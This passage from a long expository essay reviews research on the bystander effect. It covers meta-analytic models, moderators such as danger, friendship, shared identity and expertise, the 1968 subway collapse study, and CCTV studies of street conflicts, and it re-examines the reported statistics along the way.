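In the smoke study, only 10 percent of the students sitting with two passive confederates reported the smoke. Running the same conversion backwards gives a g of about −1.8, roughly five times the pooled estimate. The sample was tiny, and a rough 95 percent range runs from −3.1 to −0.6, but even the weakest effect in that range is stronger than the pooled average. This doesn't mean the experiment was flawed, since two actors who never move are an unusually strong influence, and experiments with striking results are the ones that become famous. But anyone who treats the drop from 75 to 10 percent as typical will badly overestimate the bystander effect.

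The average effect is a fall in each person's chance of acting from 75 percent when alone to 61 percent in a group, but the victim can still be much better off with more bystanders. If three bystanders decide independently, at least one will act 94 percent of the time. If they copy each other perfectly, the chance that anyone acts is 61 percent, which is lower than with one person alone. Whether bystanders copy each other therefore matters more to the victim here than the fall in each person's chance of acting.

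### One true effect or many

Fischer and colleagues got their average from a *fixed-effects model*. In its simplest form, this model assumes that every study is estimating the same true effect, and that results differ only because each study happened to sample different people. Each result g_i then gets a weight equal to 1 divided by its sampling variance v_i, so large studies count for more:

average = Σ(g_i / v_i) / Σ(1 / v_i)

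Researchers staged seizures, thefts, falls and spilled coins, and there is no reason to expect the presence of other people to matter equally in all of them. Assuming a single true effect would be sensible if 105 laboratories had all run the smoke experiment. A *random-effects model* instead assumes that each study has its own true effect, and that these effects vary around an average with variance τ². Each study's weight becomes 1/(v_i + τ²).

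The choice of model affects the average itself. Under a fixed-effects model, a study of 1,000 people counts about ten times as much as a study of 100. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.3 across studies, a random-effects model would give the larger study only about 1.4 times the weight, because even a very precise measurement of one kind of emergency is weak evidence about the others.

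It also affects how confident people should be about a new situation. With 7,700 participants, a fixed-effects estimate of −0.35 would have a 95 percent interval of very roughly −0.40 to −0.30, but that interval describes the uncertainty about the average of these particular studies. If true effects varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, then 95 percent of them would lie between about −0.94 and +0.24. If people act 75 percent of the time when alone, their rate with others present could then be anywhere from 35 to 82 percent, depending on the emergency.

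The 0.3 is only an illustration, but true effects clearly vary, since Fischer and colleagues found several conditions that changed the effect. In the extreme case, half of the studies could have a true effect of −0.7 and the other half none, and equal weights would give an average of −0.35, which is not the true effect in any of the studies.

Replication Index's *Mindful Meta-Analysis* (2025) makes a similar complaint about psychology in general. Psychologists adopted random-effects models because their studies are rarely exact repeats, but they kept focusing on the average effect. For the bystander effect, the variation between studies is more useful than the average, because the practical problem is working out which studies a new emergency most resembles.

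### What makes the effect weaker

Fischer and colleagues found that the bystander effect was weaker under these conditions:

| | Weaker effect | Stronger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | People saw the situation as dangerous | They did not |
| Perpetrator | Present | Absent |
| Cost of stepping in | Physical | Not physical |
| The other bystanders | Naive participants | Passive confederates, or people present only virtually |
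| Relationship | Not strangers | Strangers |
| Sex of the other bystanders | All male | Not all male |

The first three rows may describe many of the same studies, because an emergency with a violent attacker involves danger, a perpetrator and a risk of injury to anyone who steps in. Researchers also chose which emergencies to stage, so comparing studies cannot isolate a cause the way random assignment can. Experiments with an attacker may have differed from experiments with dropped pencils in many other ways.

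Passive confederates hold people back more than naive participants do because they have instructions to do nothing, whereas real bystanders sometimes look startled, ask what is going on or get up. The smoke study shows only a hint of this difference. The results for its naive groups imply that each member had about a 15 percent chance of acting, compared with 10 percent for students who sat with confederates. Many experiments used passive confederates to keep sessions alike, which probably exaggerates how much the presence of ordinary bystanders holds people back.

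*The responsive bystander* reports that a shared identity between bystanders and victim can make larger groups more helpful. This is another reason to doubt that group size has a fixed effect.

### Experiments on ambiguity and danger

In 1972 Russell Clark and Larry Word tested the effect of ambiguity directly by changing one feature of a staged emergency. A maintenance man fell in a room next to the participants. When he cried out in pain, he got help every time, whether one person or several had heard him. When he fell without crying out, help was much rarer. Because a group needs only one helper, the perfect response rate could hide a small drop in each person's likelihood of helping, but it rules out a large drop in the victim's chances of getting help.

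Solomon, Solomon and Stone (1978), in *Helping as a Function of Number of Bystanders and Ambiguity of Emergency*, found the same general pattern in one field study and three laboratory studies. Ambiguity reduced helping and made the presence of others more inhibiting. Social influence predicts this, because people have more reason to check how others are reacting when they can't tell what has happened than when they have heard a man scream in pain.

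Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006), in *The unresponsive bystander*, varied the danger in an experiment that Jarrett (2005) describes in *The bystander phenomenon revisited*. The 86 participants watched recordings that they thought were a live video feed of strangers meeting in the next room for a study of flirting. The first two couples chatted uneventfully. In the third clip, the man became steadily more aggressive until he was violently attacking the woman. The man was huge for some participants and skinny for others. Half of the participants watched alone and half with a confederate, who shrugged when the trouble began and said he or she didn't want to get involved.

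| Attacker | Alone | With a passive confederate |
|---|---|---|
| Skinny (low danger) | 50% | 6% |
| Huge (high danger) | 44% | 40% |

These are the shares of participants who went to help the woman. The confederate's presence almost eliminated helping when the man was skinny but made little difference when he was huge.

The experiment is decent evidence that danger weakens the bystander effect but poor evidence that danger removes it, because the groups were small. If the 86 people were split evenly, each group had 21 or 22 members, and the difference between a 44-point drop and a 4-point drop has a p-value of about 0.04. With groups of that size, the data for the huge man are compatible with company reducing helping by as much as 33 percentage points or increasing it by as much as 25.

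Diffusion of responsibility is a poor explanation for the fall in helping to 6 percent when danger was low, because the confederate had announced that he or she would not help, which should have made the participant feel more responsible. The participant may have taken the confederate's shrug as a sign that the quarrel wasn't serious, or may have felt foolish about rushing in after someone else had dismissed it.

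Fischer and Greitemeyer (2013), in *The Positive Bystander Effect*, found a reversal of the usual effect. In a field experiment involving theft, people who expected that helping could go badly for them were more likely to intervene when passive bystanders were present. Someone who might have to confront a thief could obviously use help from other people nearby, even if they have done nothing so far. One short experiment can't establish how common this reversal is, but it is a counterexample to the idea that the presence of others always inhibits action.

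### The arousal-cost-reward model

Fischer and colleagues explain the results of their meta-analysis with the *arousal-cost-reward model*, which Jane Piliavin and three other psychologists set out in 1981. In this model, seeing someone in trouble is unpleasant, and people try, not necessarily consciously, to reduce that discomfort in whichever way brings the best balance of rewards and costs. Helping may bring pride or gratitude, but also injury or embarrassment. Doing nothing may bring guilt if somebody was in trouble, but has little downside if nobody was.

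Before the 2006 experiment, Fischer and colleagues gave two reasons why danger makes people more likely to help. People recognize a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, so they become more alarmed. The victim may also be badly hurt if nobody helps, so people accept worse consequences for themselves in order to help.

This fits the moderators well but the 2006 percentages less well. If danger made people more alarmed and therefore more helpful, lone participants should have helped more when the attacker was huge. They helped slightly less, at 44 percent compared with 50 percent when he was skinny. Perhaps greater alarm and greater fear of the man canceled each other out. A simpler explanation is that danger mainly made the emergency clear. Lone participants had nobody to make them doubt their first impression in either condition, while those sitting with a confederate could dismiss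 a skinny man's aggression more easily than a huge man's.

Fischer and colleagues also use a separate explanation, physical support, for all-male groups and for bystanders who are not strangers. If danger works by making the emergency clear, it should shrink the bystander effect toward zero, whether or not the other bystanders are useful. The support explanation requires them to be useful, and it predicts that people will be more likely to act in company than alone. The 2006 experiment favors the clarity explanation, since a companion who refuses to get involved provides little support. The theft experiment favors the support explanation. Both explanations could easily be true of different emergencies.

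Clarity and danger can come apart, too. Someone with ink on their face is in no danger, and what has happened is perfectly clear, but strangers may still say nothing because they are unsure whether it is their place to mention it. In *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, Tiffanie Ng and Sara Clifton build a model around this kind of social risk. Each of N bystanders thinks there is a probability r that any one other person present, including the victim, would disapprove of them for stepping in. The chance that at least one person disapproves is:

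s = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Stepping in brings a benefit B if nobody disapproves and a harm H if somebody does, while doing nothing brings zero. If s is the chance that somebody disapproves, a bystander acts when B(1 − s) is greater than Hs. Suppose that H is twice B and that r is 15 percent. The bystander will then act only if s is below one-third. Since s is 15 percent with one bystander, 28 percent with two and 39 percent with three, this person would help alone or with one other bystander present, but not with two others.

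The model predicts that if everyone were identical, helping would stop abruptly at a certain group size, which no experiment shows. It produces a realistic gradual decline only when people differ in how much they mind embarrassment or how likely they think it is. In the smoke study, a lone student had nobody to disapprove of him, since there was no victim in the room. The model therefore implies that every lone student would report the smoke, but a quarter did not.

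Ng and Clifton acknowledge that diffusion of responsibility would fit most of the data about as well as their model does, for example if each person's chance of helping were inversely proportional to group size. Most of the 42 studies they collected tested only two or three group sizes, too few to tell one curve from another. They could compare their model with only three data sets that had at least six group sizes: restaurant tips, donations to a relief fund, and replies to an email request. None of those is an emergency, so nobody has good evidence on how the willingness to respond to a serious danger changes as a group grows from one person to twenty.

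### How to classify smoke

The moderator analyses suggest that the bystander effect is strong when a situation seems harmless and ambiguous, and weak when it is plainly dangerous. Smoke in a waiting room is hard to classify because puffs of white vapor from a vent could mean a fire that threatens everyone there, including the participant, or could be harmless.

Researchers have generally classed the emergencies in the early experiments as not dangerous. Fischer and colleagues wrote in 2006 that earlier work mainly concerned non-dangerous, non-violent emergencies, and Hodder Education's *Bystander intervention* describes the 1968 laboratory experiments in the same terms. Ng and Clifton sorted their 42 studies by type of situation. They saw a plausible bystander effect for smoke, dropped items, money and online requests, but no clear effect for falls, injuries, medical emergencies or crimes.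 Their comparison is rough, though, because it mixes individual response rates with group response rates, and a group's rate can stay flat even when each person becomes much less willing to act.

A more basic problem with classifying emergencies by how dangerous people think they are is that other bystanders can influence that judgment. The students who stayed in the smoky room said they had ruled out a fire. If other people's calm persuaded them of that, then classifying the smoke as harmless keeps the case from counting against the finding that danger weakens the bystander effect, even though the effect is what made the smoke seem harmless. The finding therefore applies only to danger that people recognize, and doesn't show that they will act when the others in the room keep them from recognizing it.

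The presence of other people may also shift judgments in either direction. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (Vázquez-González, Nardi-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people read about violence in front of varying numbers of passengers. When more passengers were present, readers judged mild violence less serious and severe violence more serious. These were judgments about written scenarios, and people often misjudge what they would do in a real one. But the pattern fits the idea that a crowd's inaction reassures people about an ambiguous event and makes an obviously serious one look worse.

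### Publication bias and the replication record

Journals have historically preferred significant results, so experiments in which the presence of others made no difference may never have reached Latané and Nida or Fischer and colleagues. Replication Index points out that the standard random-effects model gives inflated estimates when such results are missing. Many methods that correct for this bias estimate a single effect and ignore the variation between studies, so no method is ideal for research this varied.

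As a rough calculation, suppose that for every participant in the 2011 meta-analysis there was another in an unpublished study, and that the unpublished studies found no effect on average. The true average g would then be about −0.18 instead of −0.35, and the presence of other people would cut a 75 percent response rate to 69 percent instead of 61 percent. Since a bystander effect would remain even with that much missing data, publication bias more plausibly exaggerates the effect than accounts for all of it. Comparisons between types of emergency are less reliable, because they rest on fewer studies and the bias may be worse for some types than for others.

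Preregistration would make it harder for researchers to drop an inconvenient result quietly, but the seizure experiment, like the smoke experiment, appears to have no large preregistered replication. No general meta-analysis seems to have replaced the one from 2011. In 2026 Vázquez-González and colleagues still relied on a meta-analysis with the same moderators, and described the impact of other bystanders as unclear. That description is too pessimistic about the basic effect, which has appeared in dozens of different emergencies and in most published comparisons. But it is reasonable for predictions about a new kind of emergency, especially one with more than a handful of bystanders.

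## Friends, group members and experts as bystanders

In most bystander experiments, the bystanders were strangers with no special skill in dealing with the emergency. The 2011 meta-analysis found a weaker bystander effect when the bystanders knew each other. Comparing studies can't explain why, but a few experiments varied who the other people were.

### Two friends and a curtain

Latané and Judith Rodin compared friends with strangers in *A Lady in Distress* (1969). A woman posing as a market researcher gave male students a questionnaire, then went into the next office, behind a folding curtain. A few minutes later, a tape played the sounds of a crash and a scream, then of the woman crying out that she couldn't move her foot and moaning for about a minute. Students counted as helping if they went to her, called out or fetched somebody.

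| Who heard the fall | Sessions | Someone tried to help | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One man alone | 26 | 70% | 48% to 86% |
| One man with a passive confederate | 14 | 7% | 0.2% to 34% |
| Two strangers | 20 | 40% | 19% to 64% |
| Two friends | 20 | 70% | 46% to 88% |

The woman got help from 70 percent of the pairs of friends, the same rate as from men who were alone. If two men each have a 70 percent chance of helping and decide independently, at least one will help in 1 − 0.3^2, or 91 percent, of pairs, so the friends may still have made each other less likely to help. Their 70 percent rate is what we would expect if each man independently had about a 45 percent chance of helping. The equivalent figure for strangers is 23 percent.

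So friends probably held each other back too, though less than strangers did, but the evidence is not conclusive. If the true rate of helping for men alone was 48 percent, at least one of two men acting independently would help 73 percent of the time, which is about how often the pairs of friends did. The difference between friends and strangers is also less certain than its fame suggests, since 14 of 20 pairs of friends helped and 8 of 20 pairs of strangers did, which gives a p-value of about 0.11.

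Latané and Rodin thought that friends were less likely to mistake each other's hesitation for a lack of concern. The strangers glanced furtively at each other, apparently wanting to know what the other thought without showing their own worry. Friends showed their concern more openly and often talked about what to do. The better explanation for the gap is that friends are less prone to pluralistic ignorance. A man knows how his friend looks when he is worried, and can easily ask him "Did you hear that?" Diffusion of responsibility explains the gap poorly, because a man in either kind of pair had exactly one other man with him who could help.

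If that is right, a companion someone identifies with should make them more likely to help only when he lets his worry show. *A Lady in Distress* did not test a passive friend, but *Inhibition of helping behavior by a similar or dissimilar nonreactive fellow bystander* describes a similar test. Sixty male students saw a woman in apparent physical distress, either alone or with a confederate who did not react. Of those with a confederate, some believed his attitudes were much like their own and others believed they were different. Sixty-five percent of students helped when alone, 35 percent with the dissimilar confederate and 5 percent with the similar one.

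The experimenters had predicted this from the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of social comparison, in which people judge their own reactions by looking at people like themselves. Someone who seems to have quite different views may be calm for reasons of his own, but calm from someone similar is harder to dismiss. If the 60 men were split evenly, the results with the two confederates were 7 out of 20 and 1 out of 20 (p is about 0.04), which is moderately convincing evidence from one small experiment. It is still a reason not to assume that a group of like-minded people will be quicker to raise the alarm.

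### Groups that have talked beforehand

Friends might also help more because they care what the rest of the group expects of them. Rutkowski, Gruder and Romer tested this in *Group Cohesiveness, Social Norms, and Bystander Intervention* (1983), restricting communication so that participants could not read each other's faces.

The experimenters brought 144 male students to the laboratory in groups of six. Half of the groups talked for 20 minutes about college, housing and family life, and then had to find at least three ways they were alike. The other groups listened to a recording of such a conversation and did not interact. The experimenters then split each group of six into a pair and a group of four, and put each man in a separate room. The men heard over headphones as a maintenance worker, whom they had seen earlier on a ladder, crashed to the floor and cried out about his ankle.

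These are the shares who left their rooms within two minutes, after the experimenters had excluded the 17 percent who suspected a trick:

| | Groups of two | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Had talked together | 47% of 30 | 69% of 29 |
| Had heard a recording | 55% of 29 | 26% of 31 |

As usual, a larger group made each man less likely to help if the men had not talked, but it seemed to make each man more likely to help if they had. By the group formula, going from two listeners to four would cut the worker's chance of getting help from 80 to 70 percent if the men had not talked, and raise it from 72 to 99 percent if they had.

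Talking fairly clearly changed the effect of group size (p < 0.004). The evidence that it reversed the effect is weaker, because the rise from 47 to 69 percent has a p-value of about 0.12 when tested by itself. The experiment also had no men who believed they were the only listener, so it can't show whether someone in a friendly group of four is more likely to act than someone alone.

Rutkowski and colleagues argue that people who like their group follow its norms more closely, including the norm of helping people who depend on you, and that this pressure grows with the size of the group. The men's answers support only part of this. Those who had talked said they felt more responsible for helping, but they reported no more responsibility in groups of four than in groups of two. They were also more likely to expect somebody else to respond. On a simple account of diffusion of responsibility,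 that expectation should have kept them in their rooms. Perhaps a man who expects his new acquaintances to help doesn't want to be the only one who didn't.

In a second experiment, the experimenters used groups of three and varied how badly the worker seemed to need help. Before the accident, some participants overheard him say that he had been in the hospital and still felt weak. Among them, seven of eight men from groups that had got to know each other went to help, compared with none of seven from the other groups. Others overheard him say that he was back from vacation and felt great. Among them, only two of six from the acquainted groups and two of nine from the other groups went. The first difference is striking, but the experimenters had to leave out the 38 percent of participants who had suspected the accident was fake.

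Merely expecting to see people again may have a weaker effect. Rutkowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Gottlieb and Carver in which group size made no significant difference to people who expected to meet each other later. But the victim was one of the people they expected to meet, so they may have been thinking about having to face him and not about the other bystanders.

### A runner in a football shirt

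*Identity and Emergency Intervention* (2005), by Levine, Prosser and colleagues, isolated the effect of the victim's group membership by having no other bystanders present. The researchers recruited male students at Lancaster University in England who supported Manchester United, without telling them that the team mattered. Each student filled in questionnaires about being a fan, then walked alone to another building to watch a video. On the way, a runner slipped on a grass bank, held his ankle and shouted in pain. The runner wore a Manchester United shirt, a plain shirt or the shirt of Liverpool, United's bitter rivals.

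In the first study, the questionnaires were about supporting Manchester United. In the second, they were about being a football fan in general, and the experimenters said they wanted to study the positive side of being a fan, since most research dwelt on hooligans. These are the numbers who stopped to help, among those who noticed the fall:

| Runner's shirt | Questions about Manchester United | Questions about football fans |
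|---|---|---|
| Manchester United | 12 of 13 | 8 of 10 |
| Liverpool | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Plain | 4 of 12 | 2 of 9 |

In the first study, a fellow United supporter nearly always got help, while a Liverpool supporter got help about as often as someone in a plain shirt. The students seem to have favored their own side, and there is no sign that they punished the other. After thinking about football fans in general, the students helped the Liverpool supporter nearly as often as a United supporter, but the man in the plain shirt still got little help.

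The first finding is solid for such a small experiment. Levine and colleagues left out ten students, five of them in the Liverpool condition, because observers judged that they had not noticed the fall. Leaving them out could be a problem, because the observers knew which shirt the runner had on, and a student who looked away from a rival might seem not to have seen him. But the gap is still large if all ten count as failing to help, with 80 percent of students helping the runner in the United shirt, 27 percent in the plain shirt and 20 percent in the Liverpool shirt.

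The evidence that a wider identity leads people to help rivals is much weaker. In the second study, 7 of 10 students helped the person in a Liverpool shirt, and 2 of 9 helped the person in a plain shirt. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for this difference, although Levine and colleagues got 0.04 with a chi-square test. The most direct comparison is between the two studies, since 3 of 10 students helped the person in a Liverpool shirt in the first study and 7 of 10 did in the second. That difference has a p-value of about 0.18, and the experimenters did not randomly assign students to one study or the other.

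Fans who were told that the research was about their good side mostly walked past the man in the plain shirt. Being told this might have made them want to behave well, but that alone would not explain why they passed him, since helping him would have looked just as good.

The shirt made no significant difference to how serious the students thought the accident was. This suggests that shared identity affects whether people take responsibility (step three), not how they interpret the emergency (step two), though it would take a bigger sample to be confident.

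*Bystander Responses to a Violent Incident in an Immersive Virtual Environment* reports a similar result from a simulated fight. Forty male supporters of Arsenal, a London football club, each met a life-size virtual man, and then another virtual man attacked him. Participants physically stepped in more often when the victim was also an Arsenal supporter. Virtual reality lets experimenters stage violence they could not stage otherwise, but the participants knew that nobody could get hurt.

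### When the other bystanders belong to the group

Sharing an identity with a victim can make people more likely to help without changing how the presence of other bystanders affects them. To study that effect, experimenters have to vary both who the other bystanders are and how many there are. Mark Levine and Simon Crowther did this in the four experiments of *The responsive bystander*. In the first, participants responded to a scenario of street violence. More bystanders made them less inclined to step in if the bystanders were strangers, but more inclined if they were friends.

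The later experiments examined gender instead of friendship. Women were more willing to help a female victim when more women were present, but less willing when more men were. Men were also more willing to help when more women were present, but adding more men made no such difference. A shared category was neither necessary nor sufficient for a larger group to encourage helping. Levine and Crowther suggest that the effect of group size depends on what people think their group expects of them in that setting. For instance, men watching violence against a woman in front of other women may feel they ought to be protective.

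Only the fourth experiment measured real helping, and it repeated the pattern of the third, which is somewhat reassuring. But because norms can either encourage or discourage helping, they can be used to explain nearly any result afterwards. The account would be more convincing if it predicted in advance which groups would help.

A later virtual experiment suggests the opposite. It again used 40 Arsenal supporters and an attack on an Arsenal fan, but added three virtual onlookers who wore either Arsenal shirts or plain ones. Participants intervened more when the onlookers wore plain shirts. One explanation is that a participant could leave the defense of the victim to the onlookers when they were Arsenal fans too, but felt responsible when he was the only one. With ten people in each group, the experiment doesn't overturn Levine and Crowther's findings, but it does show that sharing an identity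 with the victim and sharing one with the other bystanders can have opposite effects.

There is also evidence from real violence. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology* (Levine, 2025), a review of research using digital data, cites Liebst and colleagues' analysis of security footage, in which social ties predicted who stepped in. Liebst and colleagues had expected larger numbers to make people more likely to intervene too, but each person was less likely to do so as the number of bystanders grew. Social ties can therefore matter a great deal without eliminating the ordinary bystander effect.

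Danger can also create a common identity among people who didn't arrive with one, according to the University of Sussex's *Effects of social identity on responses to mass emergency evacuation*. Among crowds of football fans in disasters, the sense of unity spread from supporters of the same team to everybody affected, and people with a stronger common identity were more likely to help each other, sometimes at serious risk to themselves. Cause and effect are hard to separate in real disasters, since helping and being helped may also make people feel united. A shared danger can unite people only after they recognize it.

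### Knowing what to do

A bystander's skill could weaken the bystander effect at nearly every step after noticing. A nurse who hears a man fall can judge from his cries whether he is badly hurt, without checking how others react. She may feel responsible for helping him. She knows what to do first, and she is unlikely to look foolish doing it.

*Subject Competence and Minimization of the Bystander Effect* (Cramer et al., 1988) compared registered nurses with students who had no medical training. Participants, either alone or with a confederate who did nothing, heard a workman fall from a ladder. The passive confederate made the students less likely to help, but the nurses helped about as often in either case.

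This is what one would expect if skill makes people less influenced by others' inaction, but nurses differ from students in more than skill. They chose a job helping people and have a professional duty to do it, so it would be surprising if they had left a man lying on the floor because a stranger stayed seated.

Pantin and Carver (1982), in *Induced Competence and the Bystander Effect*, avoided this problem by making ordinary students more competent, showing some of them a series of films about first aid and emergencies. About three weeks later, the students heard someone apparently choking. Those who had not seen the films showed the usual bystander effect, but the effect was much weaker among those who had.

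The films can't have given the students a nurse's skills, so the result suggests that *feeling* able to help is enough to reduce the influence of others. The students may also have learned from the films that people do choke and that somebody has to act quickly, which would make them quicker to recognize an emergency whether or not they felt more capable. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and neither it nor the study of nurses appears to have a large modern replication. For programs that teach people to intervene, it also matters whether such effects last.

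### Leaving it to the expert

People are more likely to act if they are skilled, but they could be less likely to act if someone else present is skilled. In Schwartz and Clausen's version of the seizure study, participants helped faster and more directly if the experimenters had given them information about how to act. Women were slower to help when there were other listeners, and slower still when one of those listeners was medically competent.

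Women who knew of a competent bystander were less likely to go to the victim themselves and more likely to report the emergency. When the other bystanders had no medical skill, women reported less but were just as likely to help directly. An expert's presence therefore seems to have changed what the women thought their own role was. Fetching help instead of stepping in is often sensible, since an untrained person can do harm by handling someone in a seizure. But it causes delay, and the expert may not have heard anything.

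Both effects were especially strong among women who readily accepted reasons for denying responsibility. Knowing that a doctor is also listening is a very good reason, perhaps the best. The finding may not apply to men, and it comes from a single experiment with many conditions.

Participants in a seizure study can't see the expert, so they can leave the helping to him, but his calm can't reassure them. If they could see him, his calm should be far more persuasive than a layperson's. Suppose that both would stay seated 95 percent of the time when nothing is wrong. In a real emergency, the layperson is unsure and stays seated half the time, while the expert stays seated only 5 percent of the time. Seeing the layperson sit still multiplies the odds that nothing is wrong by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and seeing the expert sit still multiplies them by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Someone who started at even odds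 should end up about 66 percent sure that nothing is wrong after watching the layperson, and 95 percent sure after watching the expert.

Those percentages are invented, but they illustrate how deferring to an expert can be wise and still go badly wrong. The factor of 19 applies only if the expert has noticed the problem and would act on it. If he is also waiting to see what other people do, and would stay seated in half of all real emergencies, his calm is no better evidence of safety than the layperson's. Someone watching him can't easily tell whether he is waiting on others or has judged the situation for himself.

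An expert who speaks up could encourage action as strongly as a calm one discourages it. In Bickman's telepathy experiment, an ordinary student's cry of alarm made other participants go for help faster. A doctor's ought to be more convincing, but none of these experiments tested that, or what happens when an expert stays visibly calm.

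## Helping in real public places

Most of the experiments described so far took place in university buildings, where some participants held back because they were afraid of spoiling a study. In *Good Samaritanism* (1969), Irving Piliavin, Judith Rodin and Jane Piliavin staged an emergency on the New York subway, among passengers who did not know they were in an experiment.

### A collapse on the subway

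In the spring of 1968, teams of four students rode express trains that ran for about seven and a half minutes without stopping. Roughly 70 seconds into the trip, one of the four staggered forward, collapsed and lay on his back looking at the ceiling. On some trips he carried a cane, and on others he smelled of liquor and carried a bottle in a paper bag. Two teammates recorded who helped and how soon. The fourth was supposed to help after a set delay, to see whether passengers would follow an example, but passengers usually helped before then.

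| Victim | Trips | Passengers helped unprompted | Exact 95% interval | Median time to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a cane | 65 | 62 (95%) | 87% to 99% | 5 seconds |
| Apparently drunk | 38 | 19 (50%) | 33% to 67% | 109 seconds |

The median times come from trips on which no teammate was due to step in. When passengers helped, more than one did so about 60 percent of the time. The numbers of trips are uneven partly because one student disliked playing the drunk and used the cane when he shouldn't have. That weakens the comparison a little, but the gap is too large for it to matter much.

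It is less clear why the drunk man got less help. Passengers may have been afraid of him, blamed him for his condition, or thought he only needed to sleep it off. Only in the last case would they have failed to see an emergency.

The experimenters expected help to come more slowly when more passengers were nearby, as it had in the seizure study, but larger groups were if anything quicker. However, they timed the first person to help, which measures the group rather than any one passenger. An average of eight or nine people were at the end of the car where the man fell. If they acted independently, each would need only about a 30 percent chance of helping for the man with the cane to get help 95 percent of the time. An 8 percent chance each would be enough to account for how often the drunk man got help. A typical car held about 43 people, so the experimenters could not find out what a passenger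 would have done alone. The presence of others may have made each passenger much less likely to help without leaving the victim any worse off.

### Public conflicts on camera

Experimenters can't ethically stage a real fight, so Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I be Helped?*, used footage from street cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. City employees watching the cameras live had instructions to record every conflict, from mild but animated disagreements to serious violence. The researchers kept 219 of the 1,225 clips, dropping other kinds of incident (such as thefts and traffic accidents), conflicts where police or paramedics were already present, and clips too dark or broken up to follow.

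The researchers counted bystanders as intervening if they made calming gestures, touched someone soothingly, got between the opponents, pulled an aggressor away, comforted a victim or helped someone who was hurt. This definition is generous, since an open-handed gesture was enough. But the footage had no sound, so they missed anyone who only shouted at the opponents to stop. Counting comfort made almost no difference, because in a random sample of 85 clips, only one showed a bystander comforting a victim when nobody had intervened in another way first.

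At least one bystander intervened in 199 of the 219 conflicts, or 90.9 percent (95% interval 86 to 94 percent). On average, 16 bystanders were present and 3.8 of them intervened. Only about 23 percent of bystanders did anything the researchers could see. A newspaper could accurately report either that victims nearly always get help or that about three-quarters of onlookers don't visibly intervene.

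Earlier studies of violence found much lower group rates of intervention. Philpot and colleagues cite two studies of police files, in which bystanders intervened in 11 and 74 percent of cases, and observers' reports from bars, in which they intervened in 26 to 40 percent. They argue that files and on-the-spot observers miss much of what happens in a chaotic fight. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in which incidents they included and what they counted as intervening, so the nine-in-ten rate should not be treated as universal.

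The researchers found no significant difference between the three countries, which surprised them because people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public. But there were only 20 clips in which nobody intervened, too few for a precise comparison. The data are compatible with the odds of help in Amsterdam being anywhere from about a fifth of those in Cape Town to nearly twice as high.

### At least one bystander or any one bystander

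In the footage Philpot and colleagues studied, each additional bystander multiplied the odds that at least one person helped the victim by 1.10 (95% interval 1.03 to 1.18). They say they did not test whether each bystander was less likely to help in company than alone. *Will someone help?* (2019), an article in InPsych, the magazine of the Australian Psychological Society, misreports the figure as a rise in the likelihood that "an individual will intervene", which would contradict the bystander effect.

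A victim can be more likely to get help in a larger group even though each bystander is less likely to act. If somebody intervenes in 80 percent of conflicts with five bystanders, the odds of intervention are 4 to 1. Ten more bystanders would multiply those odds by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, and raise the victim's chance of getting help to 91 percent. If bystanders act independently, each one's chance of acting would fall from about 28 percent in the group of five to about 15 percent in the group of fifteen.

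If each person's chance of helping had stayed at 28 percent, at least one of fifteen bystanders would have helped 99 percent of the time. The researchers found a much smaller rise, so their result looks more like evidence for a bystander effect than against one. It isn't proof, because the rise would also be small if bystanders copied each other, or if some conflicts were too trivial for anyone to intervene, however many people were there.

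### Which bystanders step in

To learn about individuals, researchers have to follow each bystander separately. *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention* (Liebst, Philpot and colleagues, 2019) did this with footage of 81 police-reported assaults in central Copenhagen. Somebody intervened in 85 percent of the assaults, but the odds that any particular bystander would intervene fell by 72 percent for about every 26 extra people present (two standard deviations), or roughly 5 percent for each extra person. A bystander with a 30 percent chance of acting would have about an 11 percent chance if 26 more people were there.

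Liebst and colleagues suggest that this fall could reflect *helping saturation*, in which only so many people are needed to break up a fight, rather than people in a crowd feeling less responsible. In earlier footage from Britain, that number was about three. If three people always step in, half of a group of six will intervene but only a tenth of a group of thirty, even if nobody in the larger group is apathetic or afraid of looking foolish. Timing could distinguish the two explanations. If people hold back only because others have already stepped in, the size of the crowd shouldn't affect how readily they act before anyone has moved. Researchers could check this second by second in the footage, but Liebst and colleagues did not.

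Knowing somebody in the fight mattered far more than the size of the crowd. Bystanders who did had more than 20 times the odds of intervening (95% interval 10 to 42). If a stranger had a 5 percent chance of stepping in, a friend would have about a 50 percent chance. Some of this gap may be an artifact. The coders judged who knew whom mainly from how people behaved, so they may have been more likely to label someone as a friend if that person intervened. However, they checked the police files in doubtful cases, and even a tenfold difference in odds would be very large.

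That makes the nine-in-ten figure less reassuring for someone who is out alone. Philpot and colleagues counted everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander, including any friends the two had brought. Someone attacked among strangers may well be less likely to get help. Friends are not always helpful, either. In Copenhagen, joining the fight counted as intervening, and about one in six of those who intervened only threatened, shoved or hit people.

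### The risk of getting hurt

*Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners* (Liebst, Philpot and colleagues, 2020) examined how often bystanders who stepped into a fight were attacked, using 93 of the clips from the three countries. Of 337 people who only tried to calm things down, 12 (3.6 percent) were physically attacked. Six were hit once, five were shoved several times, and nobody used a weapon on them. Of 602 people who stayed out of it, one was attacked.

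People who stepped in faced a higher risk of being attacked in the Copenhagen assaults, which were serious enough to reach the police. Just over one in ten of those who only tried to calm things down were attacked. In the three-country footage, the severity of the violence just before someone stepped in made no clear difference to this risk, but there were so few attacks to analyze that the researchers could easily have missed an effect.

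These figures also cover only people who chose to intervene. A man who sees a knife and stays on the other side of the road isn't counted in the 3.6 percent rate. The low rate is good evidence that people who step in usually judge the danger well or are lucky, but weaker evidence that those who stayed back would have been equally safe if they had stepped in.

### Limits of the footage

The footage rarely shows a bystander alone, so researchers can compare larger crowds only with smaller ones. The Copenhagen data suggest that this matters, because each additional bystander made less difference as the crowd grew. If helping drops most when a second or third person arrives, street cameras in a busy city center will rarely record that drop.

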